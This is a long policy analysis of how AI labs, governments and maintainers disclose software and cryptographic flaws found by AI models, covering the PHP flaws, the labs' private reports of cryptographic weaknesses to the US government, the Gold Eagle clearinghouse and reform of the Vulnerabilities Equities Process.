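The plan adds to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which the company introduced in June 2025 for flaws it finds in other people's software. Under that policy, OpenAI keeps reports private at first and usually waits for the vendor or maintainer to agree before publishing. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before OpenAI sends it, whereas Anthropic has sent most of its reports without an outside check.

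On timing, the policy reads: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI may publish without consent in these cases:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- the vendor or maintainer can't be reached or doesn't respond;
- the vendor or maintainer is unlikely to act, or hasn't acted diligently after being told;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
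- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also go ahead with publication if timelines shift or the two sides differ materially over severity or patching. These exceptions are so broad that OpenAI can use them to justify almost any publication or delay. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

Another clause lets OpenAI report a flaw to CISA, national response teams and similar bodies without the maintainer's consent, "in addition to, or instead of" telling the maintainer. OpenAI could therefore tell a government agency about the missing password check in the hospitals' file server without telling the three volunteers who could fix it. Such a clause makes sense when a maintainer has disappeared, since an agency may be able to find them or warn users, but this one isn't limited to those cases.

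### Flexible timing or a deadline?

The best argument for flexibility is that some fixes take a long time. PHP's developers had to choose a repair that wouldn't break millions of websites. The fix then had to pass through Linux distributions and hosting companies before it reached servers, whereas a browser maker can send an update straight to its users. Anthropic's new 30-day limit for critical flaws would have run out in September. Publishing then would have shown attackers how to get into most of the web before site owners had a fix to install, though exceptions in Anthropic's policy would probably have applied.

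However, PHP would have met Project Zero's current 90-day limit, and may have come close to meeting the 60-day limit that applies from February. The case is therefore evidence against a very short deadline, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

The history of the older flaw is the best argument for a deadline. PHP's developers knew about it in 2024, had no deadline, and argued for months. A rule that somebody would publish the flaw on day 90 might have forced them to accept an imperfect fix. It might also have achieved nothing, since a deadline doesn't give volunteers more hours to work. A working exploit, together with people and money to help with the repair, ended the delay.

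Patch the Planet supplied that help, which probably did more for PHP's users than any publication rule would have. But OpenAI can't assemble a two-month coalition for every flaw. On 4 November it announced that an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, these flaws let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it, so they are less urgent than PHP2Shell. Still, the maintainers and users of a smaller project that received even 20 such reports would want to know how long the maintainers had to fix the flaws.

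OpenAI could keep most of the flexibility and still set an outer limit, say 90 days, that it would exceed only if the maintainers asked and it published the reason afterwards. This would have changed nothing for PHP, but it would matter when a fix is delayed, because OpenAI currently decides what counts as "diligence".

### Who hears early, and who leaks

Close to 100 companies knew about the flaws before the release, but the owners of millions of websites did not. Most of those owners couldn't have done much with the information, since they get PHP from a distributor or hosting company. But some run their own servers and need days to arrange an update. If a hospital in that position were considered for early access, needing more time than a cloud company would count in its favour, but it may have no security staff who can handle a secret, which would count against it.

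The tests also don't correspond closely to company size. *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) points out that much of the web gets PHP for Ubuntu and Debian from packages maintained by one largely unpaid volunteer, Ondřej Surý. Fixed packages appeared on Surý's site about 15 minutes after the release, so he had probably had time to prepare. A list of the largest technology companies would have left him out, much as the preparations for Spectre and Meltdown left out small cloud providers.

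The obvious remedy is to tell more people, but that makes a leak more likely. If n organisations know and each independently has the same chance p of leaking before the release, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which has the same form as the rediscovery formula. The values of p below are hypothetical.

| Organisations told | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
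| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, a leak is more likely than not. In practice the chances aren't equal or independent, and one careless company can add more risk than 50 careful ones.

The risk of a leak also grows with time, which is why the plan leaves the widest notice until late. If ten organisations know for eight weeks and 90 more know for only the last week, the total exposure is 170 "organisation-weeks". If all 100 know from the start, it is 800. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret per week, the chance of at least one leak is about 16% in the first case and 55% in the second.

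A leak can help someone find a flaw even if it contains little detail. In August the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised projects to announce only that a security release was coming and its date, never the component or the symptom. Chainguard seems to have learned little more than that, and by Lorenc's account it found one of the flaws the same night. He had a motive to stress how easy this was, because it was part of his defence for releasing early. But if he is right, Project Zero's practice of naming a product within a week of reporting a flaw in it is riskier than it looked in 2025.

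Telling governments creates a different risk, which is that the agencies told could pass the details to colleagues who break into foreign networks. The US equities charter requires no review once the vendor knows about a flaw, and PHP's maintainers had known about these since August. As reported, the plan doesn't require agencies told in the third stage to promise not to pass the details on in this way. There is no sign that any agency did so with the PHP flaws. OpenAI could make such a promise a condition of early notice, but it couldn't check whether an agency kept it.

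### Two finders and a possible third

Calif and Wiz both reported the flaws to PHP, so everyone involved knew that both had found them. A third finder who planned to exploit the flaws would have kept the discovery secret.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes Wiz as one of the organisations that verified Calif's discovery, but OpenAI says that Wiz discovered the flaws independently. If OpenAI is right, at least three groups, including the 2024 auditors, had come across the older flaw without help. Chainguard then came across it with the help of a hint.

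What we can infer from this about attackers depends on how many teams were looking. If five capable teams searched PHP in 2026 and two succeeded, any skilled attacker who tried had a good chance. If 200 searched, each had a small chance, but some were probably hostile. In both cases, a second report is a reason to worry that someone else found the flaw and didn't report it. The attempt that Amazon saw on 17 October may have come from such a person, or from somebody who heard a rumour the day before.

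A second independent report should therefore shorten the timetable, but OpenAI's plan doesn't include such a report among the events that reopen the timetable. In this case the developers may not have been able to go any faster, but once they knew that secrecy was weaker than it had seemed, they could have told distributors and the makers of traffic filters sooner and accepted a higher risk of a leak.

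### Patching other people's systems

OpenAI ended its proposal by asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should be, how to weigh wide notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix old versions that no longer get security updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch systems that they "own or are authorized to manage" but have lost administrative access to.

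In that form the question is fairly easy. A city that has lost the password to its own web server could use the flaw to get in and then fix it, without wronging anyone. The question is harder in the future that OpenAI describes next, in which a permanent scan of the whole internet either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites itself, because most of those owners won't have authorised the scan or the patches.

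There is a case for acting anyway, because many small websites have no one looking after them and attackers can use a captured server against other people. The closest precedent is from the United States, where a court in April 2021 let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers without asking the owners first. But the FBI did not patch the servers.

Patching changes how a system works. PHP's developers had spent months in 2024 worrying that a fix would break existing sites, and the version they finally released contained a new hard limit on memory. An owner who installs that version and sees a page fail can go back to the old one and investigate. If a stranger has installed it overnight, the owner may not know why the page failed, or whether the intruder meant to help or to steal. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm and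 installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic clogged many of the networks it was supposed to protect.

Alerting owners carries far less risk, and hosting companies can often patch the sites they manage under their existing contracts. For abandoned servers, a court order limited to one flaw would at least give someone outside the AI developer a chance to refuse. Otherwise, the developer that found the flaw and wrote the patch would alone decide whose machines to enter.

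## Weaknesses in cryptography reported first to the US government

On 2 December 2026 US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their discoveries, which they had reported privately to the US government. PHP's developers had used their two months of secrecy to prepare a fix, but nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics that way. The world's computers have to move to different methods, which takes years.

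### Why mathematics is harder to repair than code

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets people sign messages and programs so that others can check who made them. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects.

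Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before set up a secure connection. It depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In a system called RSA, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer can do this instantly, but working out the primes from the product can take longer than anyone could wait. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, and cryptographers assume they are mainly because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, called these assumptions shaky and warned three months before the announcement that AI might break them. Neither the government nor the labs have said whether the new weaknesses affect RSA or any other particular system.

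Suppose the hospitals' file server encrypts scans sent to a doctor's computer. When a maintainer forgot the password check, three volunteers could put it back. But if the mathematics behind the encryption is weak, their program can follow its specification and still be unsafe, and so can every other program that uses the same method. Nobody owns the method. NIST publishes cryptography standards, but thousands of companies and open-source projects write their own code from them.

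Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because both ends of a connection must support the new one before either can drop the old one. A hospital, for example, has to update the server, the doctors' computers and any scanners that send it pictures, some of which may have the old method built into a chip.

Even a finished migration doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded earlier. The mathematician Michele Mosca described this problem with three numbers: the years the data must stay secret (x), the years the migration will take (y), and the years until attackers can break the old method (z). If x + y is greater than z, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

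Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs five years to migrate to new encryption, and attackers will break the old method in ten. Someone who records all the traffic can then read five years of it, and the newest of those records will become readable 15 years too early. If the hospital migrates in two years, it exposes only two years of traffic. Signatures are less exposed, because a forger must break the old method while people still trust it.

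The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, already exist. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes them as a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind most of today's public-key systems, though nobody has built one yet. NIST published its first three finished post-quantum standards in 2024. They run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics, which the two labs say does not share the weaknesses they found.

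### From private talks to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

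The public learned of the discoveries on Wednesday 2 December from two documents that seemed to disagree. In one, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA also signed a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

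Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true. The NSA wrote its notice for people who may need to keep secrets for decades, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year is still a significant threat to those people. The three agencies also ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few targets. But most readers had no way of knowing which interpretation was right.

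Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call to migrate the same day. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Other specialists urged calm. Rob Joyce, who had released the US equities charter in 2017, called the warning a strategic priority but not a tactical emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

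On Thursday The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The NSA made the request some weeks before the warning.

Bitcoin depends on digital signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Its price fell from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to around $43,300 by Saturday. It rose to almost $44,700 within three minutes of the labs' statement that day, then fell back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The labs had not said whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin's signatures, so traders had little information to act on.

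### What the labs said and what they kept secret

In the joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The labs said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and had since worked closely with it, "including close consultation on what to disclose and when", while stressing the need to move "responsibly and quickly".

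These words don't show who had the final say. If the government was only consulted, the labs could have published against its advice, though they may have felt unable to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a podcast broadcast the next day, saying the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when" for itself, according to the Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

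As of 6 December, neither the labs nor the government had made public:

- which cryptographic methods have the weaknesses, and how much weaker they are than people thought;
- how the attacks work, and how the models found them;
- when each lab made its discovery and when it told the government;
- whether the two labs found the same weaknesses;
- which other governments and companies heard in advance;
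- who will decide when to release the details, and by what date.

Because the dates are secret, outsiders can't check whether the labs reported "promptly". Either lab could post a hash of its report, as Anthropic does for ordinary software flaws, but the joint statement mentions no such record.

If the two labs found the same weakness, that would be strong evidence that a third capable lab could find it too. If they found different weaknesses, that would be less direct evidence of rediscovery, but it would suggest that more remain to be found.

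### Reasons to tell a government first

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it to whoever can fix it. For a widely used cryptographic method, a government is closer to filling that role than any company, because NIST sets standards that much of the world follows and the NSA advises on protecting the most sensitive American systems. Both labs' written policies were already compatible with reporting such flaws to a government first. OpenAI's policy allows it to report to government bodies without a maintainer's consent, and Anthropic's allows a separate timetable for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

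The usual argument for a deadline also fails here, because the threat of publication could not make every hospital, bank and telephone company replace its cryptography in 90 days. If the labs published a working attack while most systems still used the old method, attackers could exploit those systems for years.

Defenders can meanwhile do much of the necessary work without the details, because the advice to adopt post-quantum standards is the same whether the old method is slightly or much weaker than expected. CERT/CC describes a similar option for finders of ordinary flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI are following the advice themselves and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

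Governments can also warn allies. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the NSA had briefed it, and its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His judgement is useful because he works for a different government, though his agency is part of GCHQ, which breaks codes as the NSA does.

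Intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Every additional person who knows a method increases that risk. VandeHei thought the companies and the administration had handled the problem smartly and proactively, and reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

### What secrecy costs other people

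Britain and Cloudflare knew something of the danger before the public did, and other governments and firms may have too. Everyone else learned of it from a press release, at the same time as any attacker. Early knowledge is useful because migration takes so long. A telephone company that learned in September, for example, could have changed an equipment order it signed in November. A discovery that can move the price of bitcoin by a quarter also lets anyone who hears of it early make money.

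The advice to move everything also doesn't tell an operator what to move first. A hospital with 40 systems and money to update ten this year would want to know which of them use the affected methods. It might be able to switch some to an older method with no known problem while it waits for post-quantum versions. Withholding the names of the affected methods protects the systems that would be easiest to attack, but makes those systems harder for their owners to find.

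The names may not stay secret for long. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, and at least one cryptographer has already tried to infer the discovery from that list. A patch reveals a software flaw in much the same way, though a list of methods reveals far less than a changed line of code. Rival labs also know from the announcement that models can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which may be enough to prompt a capable team to start looking.

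Outsiders also can't check how severe the weaknesses are. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher and longtime critic of government surveillance, complains about this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Academic cryptographers had said little about the private findings, and he understood that those who knew were sworn to secrecy. NIST named no algorithms in its only statement, posted late on 3 December. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones, but did not seem to address the private discoveries.

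Soghoian fears that organisations without solid information will rush to change their cryptography, which can put important systems out of action. In the years before 2000, companies had time to plan and test repairs to software that could not handle the new date. He expects a similar effort now, but without that preparation. A manager who hears both "significant threat" and "no immediate threat" may instead do nothing, not knowing how severe the problem is.

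Without publishing an attack, the labs could give outsiders more assurance by letting independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and then publish a short judgement of their severity. In principle, a lab could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the information behind it, to show that its attack works with a stated amount of computation. The lab would probably still have to name the cryptographic method it could break.

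### An agency that also breaks codes

A weakness in widely used encryption would help the NSA's spying at least as much as EternalBlue did, because the agency could use it on traffic it has already recorded. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

His distrust has a precedent. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that cryptography needs. Communications that relied on it became easy to decrypt, according to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The discovery made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own standards. Some of them may now hesitate to follow the NSA's advice even if it is good.

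The warning is evidence that the NSA cares about more than reading other people's messages, since every organisation that migrates becomes harder to spy on. But the NSA can give honest advice and still benefit from the weakness. American classified systems will probably move first, many foreign targets will take years, and messages already recorded will stay readable whatever anyone does now.

The NSA may also have known about the weaknesses already. Soghoian notes that it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that almost nothing is public about what they have achieved since the Second World War. If the NSA did know, he argues, its silence deprived everyone of the years in which they could have migrated calmly. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is only weak evidence that the NSA did not know, because it might not tell an ally about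 its best methods. No public evidence settles whether it knew.

The equities process would normally weigh the NSA's interest against everyone else's, but Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks on cryptography. If he is right, the NSA, which is also the process's secretariat, would not have to put such a discovery before the other agencies. The Commerce Department could still object informally, but it would have no vote and no annual review at which to raise the issue again.

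### Pausing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who shared the 2012 Turing Award for laying the theoretical foundations of cryptography, accepts delaying publication but opposes stopping the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes responsible disclosure as essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and protect themselves. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI labs, security agencies and cryptographers.

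Goldwasser objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptography became strong because many people openly tried to break it, and the systems that survived earned trust. She also argues that mathematical discoveries can't be assumed to stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses, and defenders won't have been warned. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

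Officials can answer that a lab creates something worth stealing when it works out an attack, and that a thief gets nothing if the lab stops first. This argument is serious while foreign labs are well behind or not looking, but it weakens as they catch up. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, the delay already equals most of the lead the pause was meant to protect.

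Her distinction is also hard to maintain in practice. Researchers can't check a discovery or build on it without seeing the details, so long secrecy slows research even if nobody orders a pause. A delay with an end date would do less damage, but the labs and the government haven't announced one.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser for the claim that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, but did not mention that they had reportedly paused some of their own research. According to Geo News, sources told Reuters that this work had been on hold at Anthropic since October and that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, also at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

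The sources also described rules that the NSA has proposed to the companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to use AI models to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

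Giving the government a first look would require labs to do what Anthropic and OpenAI did by choice. A lab that found a weakness affecting mainly European banks would have to tell an American spy agency before it told the banks. The clearance rule could also exclude many of the labs' own experts, who come from all over the world. One source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own research.

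In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. Soghoian expects the same result now, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". That is probably true over several years. A head start of a few months might still be useful, but only if defenders use it to migrate away from the weak cryptography.

### A discovery that became public

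On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published papers about a different discovery, which concerned lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Several post-quantum methods depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic had identified an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser judged that the attack applied only to certain lattices with extra structure and would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". It did not improve attacks that ordinary computers can run against mainstream lattice systems. The two labs said the weaknesses they had reported privately were unrelated to these papers.

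| Discovery | Danger today | Remedy | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured lattices | None known, since the attack needs a machine nobody has | Larger keys or unstructured lattices, if the attack ever becomes practical | The papers |
| Weaknesses reported privately | Not immediate, according to the labs | Years of migration to post-quantum methods | That they exist |

The simplest explanation for the different treatment is that the findings pose different levels of danger to users. The lattice attack threatens nobody yet, and publishing it early gives standards bodies time to respond. The private discoveries affect cryptography that people use now, and fixing it is slow.

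Publication also worked well for the lattice papers. Within days, outside cryptographers had read the argument and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Outsiders cannot assess the private discoveries, so the public has to trust the institutions that decided to keep them secret.

The NSA's interests would explain the difference equally well. An attack on widely used cryptography could be far more useful to a spy agency than one that needs an imaginary computer. It would also be more dangerous to users, so outsiders can't tell from these two cases whether that danger or the attack's value to spies mattered more.

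The reported pause, which Geo News says began in October, did not stop every publication, since Anthropic published the lattice papers during it. If the NSA gets the first look it wants, a lab that makes a similar discovery next year might have to show it to the agency before announcing it.

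## The US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws and proposals to reform the equities process

The US government wants AI developers to tell it about ordinary software flaws as well as weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026 it opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of AI-found flaws, checks them and helps get them fixed. Companies take part voluntarily. At launch the government did not say whether its intelligence agencies may use what companies submit. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) will often not apply to these submissions. Two experts on that process argue that it has to change because AI will find so many flaws.

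### From submission to patch

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to the clause quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. It opened on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

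Treasury houses the programme, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos, which may explain the choice of Treasury. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) as the programme's managers.

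Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, a website that the government operates with CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The site also accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Suppose models at two AI companies find the missing password check in the hospitals' file server, and both companies submit it. Gold Eagle's software is meant to confirm that the flaw is real and merge the two reports. Automated tools then rank the flaw against the others in the queue, and CERT/CC's staff decide whether to coordinate a repair. If they do, they can add the three volunteers and the maker of the storage box to the case. Everyone they add can read the original report, according to CERT/CC's *Reporter FAQ*. Once a patch exists, the clearinghouse is supposed to help get it to the hospitals.

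Gold Eagle also tries to coordinate which software each company scans for flaws. If five companies are scanning the same browser while nobody is scanning a file server, officials would like some of them to switch to the server.

The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures and did not name the participating companies. Anthropic has said it will take part. In August, CISA and Treasury released the software for sorting reports, according to Jamison's (2026) *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

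According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to open a new reporting platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use it after 17 November. CISA's August guidance on Gold Eagle had directed people to the older site. If the change went ahead on schedule, a developer who still follows that guidance will reach CERT/CC, but CISA may not act on the report.

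### Doubts about staffing, speed and trust

A month after the launch, security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle might struggle to handle the reports it was inviting. Katie Moussouris said CERT/CC didn't have money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. From January, Anthropic will allow 30 days for a serious flaw, and a month in the queue would use up all of that time.

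Moussouris's company, Luta Security, compares a clearinghouse that can't process what it takes in to "an organism without a digestive system". The comparison fits Anthropic's reports, most of which still have no known patch. Sorting flaws better would not give volunteers more time to fix them.

Trust may be a problem too. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors had worked with CERT/CC for decades but had no such relationship with Treasury. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

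They have good reason to hesitate, because a central database of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for thieves. CERT/CC held such reports long before Gold Eagle, but a larger collection is worth more effort to steal. European legislators reduced a similar risk by letting companies leave technical details out of their first warnings. Gold Eagle can't easily do the same, since nobody can confirm a flaw without knowing how it works. On its reporting form, CERT/CC asks for enough technical detail to understand the flaw and, if possible, a proof of concept.

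Some critics would rather not have the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Several industry groups already coordinate repairs, including Akrites (which Anthropic and OpenAI helped found), Lightwell (from IBM and Red Hat) and Athena (from Chainguard). Stamos is right that another office to receive flaw reports adds little by itself, but the number of unpatched flaws suggests that the private sector isn't coping as well as he says.

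The same experts saw several good uses for Gold Eagle. Moussouris thought that checking reports, removing duplicates and telling everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". She was less hopeful about coordinating the search for flaws, because researchers around the world will scan whatever they like. But the government could at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's work.

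Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard broke the PHP embargo, thought concern about false reports was a bit outdated because companies had become much better at using the models. He thought government had a more important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can help a power company decide which of 50 patches to install first. It could also publicise patches that users have written for software that nobody supports any more. Lorenc runs a rival coordination scheme, but he expected people to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination, as the PHP flaws did.

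Moussouris asked officials to record now how long repairs take, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether Gold Eagle helped.

### Can an intelligence agency use a submitted flaw?

The White House presented Gold Eagle as a programme for repairing software, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". But the launch statement contains nothing about intelligence use or the VEP, and the administration did not say whether agencies could use submitted flaws. In September Wiley Rein was still advising companies to find out how the government would protect their information, perhaps through contract terms or later policies.

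The VEP charter gives a partial answer, which depends on whom the developer tells first. If the AI developer tells the file server's volunteers before it tells Gold Eagle, the VEP doesn't apply, because the people who can fix the flaw already know about it. An agency that sees the report could then use the flaw without asking anyone.

If the developer tells only Gold Eagle, the flaw is new to the government and unknown to the maintainers. An agency that wanted to keep it secret would seem to need the review board's approval. However, the charter exempts research findings that are due for quick disclosure, and that exemption may apply because Gold Eagle exists to disclose flaws quickly. If so, CISA could pass the flaw to the volunteers without a review, and another agency might use it in the meantime.

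Telling the maintainers first is better for hospitals, even though it takes the flaw out of the VEP. An agency may be able to use the flaw for a few weeks, but it can no longer hide the flaw from the people who could fix it. Under the VEP, the board could let the agency hide it from them for years.

It is also unclear whether the government must pass every submission on for repair. CERT/CC normally tells vendors about the cases it accepts, but it doesn't have to accept every report. Under the federal law behind CISA's disclosure programme, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" develop procedures for coordinating disclosures but isn't required to.

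The NSA helped to shape the clearinghouse, and federal agencies are among those due to receive its confirmed findings. That doesn't mean NSA hackers can read the incoming reports, but a company deciding whether to take part needs to know whether they can. A written ban on using submissions for intelligence would settle the question. Security specialists asked for the same ban in Europe. A US ban would take little from the agencies, since a flaw that is being patched is useful for spying only for a short time, and companies might submit reports they would otherwise withhold.

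### A process built for a few flaws

In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the surge in flaws found by AI "demands changes" to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the US government uses to decide which flaws to keep for offensive operations. In their headline, they call for "moving beyond" the VEP. Daniel's view carries some weight because he revived the process in 2014.

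A flood of submissions would strain the VEP's five-day response times and its monthly board meetings. If agencies submitted 100 flaws a year and agreed on 90 of them, the board would average fewer than one dispute a month. With 10,000 submissions and the same rate of agreement, every agency would have to assess about 40 flaws each working day, and the board would face about 83 disputes at each meeting. If each dispute took 15 minutes, the meeting would last almost 21 hours.

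Ten thousand flaws is a hypothetical number, but finding that many would cost only about $13 million at the price per flaw that OpenAI paid for its Linux findings.

The increase in AI-found flaws adds to the VEP board's work, though, only if agencies find the flaws themselves or hear about them before the vendors do. Flaws that AI companies report straight to maintainers don't add to it. The board's workload therefore depends largely on how much the government uses AI to look for flaws.

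Officials openly describe using AI for defense. Under Trump's order, the clearinghouse is to discover flaws as well as collect reports of them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and its partners would "continue to harness frontier AI capabilities". The launch statement didn't name any models or say how many flaws they had found. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the order also set up a separate process, still being developed in July, for testing advanced models and giving the government early access to them. An intelligence agency with early access could search widely used software for flaws before most defenders had the same model.

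Less is known about offensive use. In a discussion Cybersecurity Dive published in the first half of 2026, the journalist Eric Geller doubted that the NSA, the CIA or British intelligence relied on Mythos for attacks, because they already had some of the world's best hackers. He was guessing, and even skilled hackers can save time by having a model read code.

A second problem for the VEP is that many retained flaws won't stay secret until the next yearly review if AI makes rediscovery much more common. More people can now search for flaws without anyone noticing. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run without an AI company watching. American and British government testers judged the model well below the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks, so this example is more a warning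 about future risk than a measure of today's.

The board could deal with much of the volume by changing its defaults. It could automatically release any flaw that no agency asked to keep within five days of its submission, so that officials spent time only on contested flaws. It could let an agency keep a flaw for a limited period, say three months, and then tell the vendor unless the agency won a new vote. But such rules would need enforcing, and a president can change the current charter at will. Willcockson proposed in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that agencies' disclosure of zero-days be put under a legal framework, which would be harder to abandon quietly.

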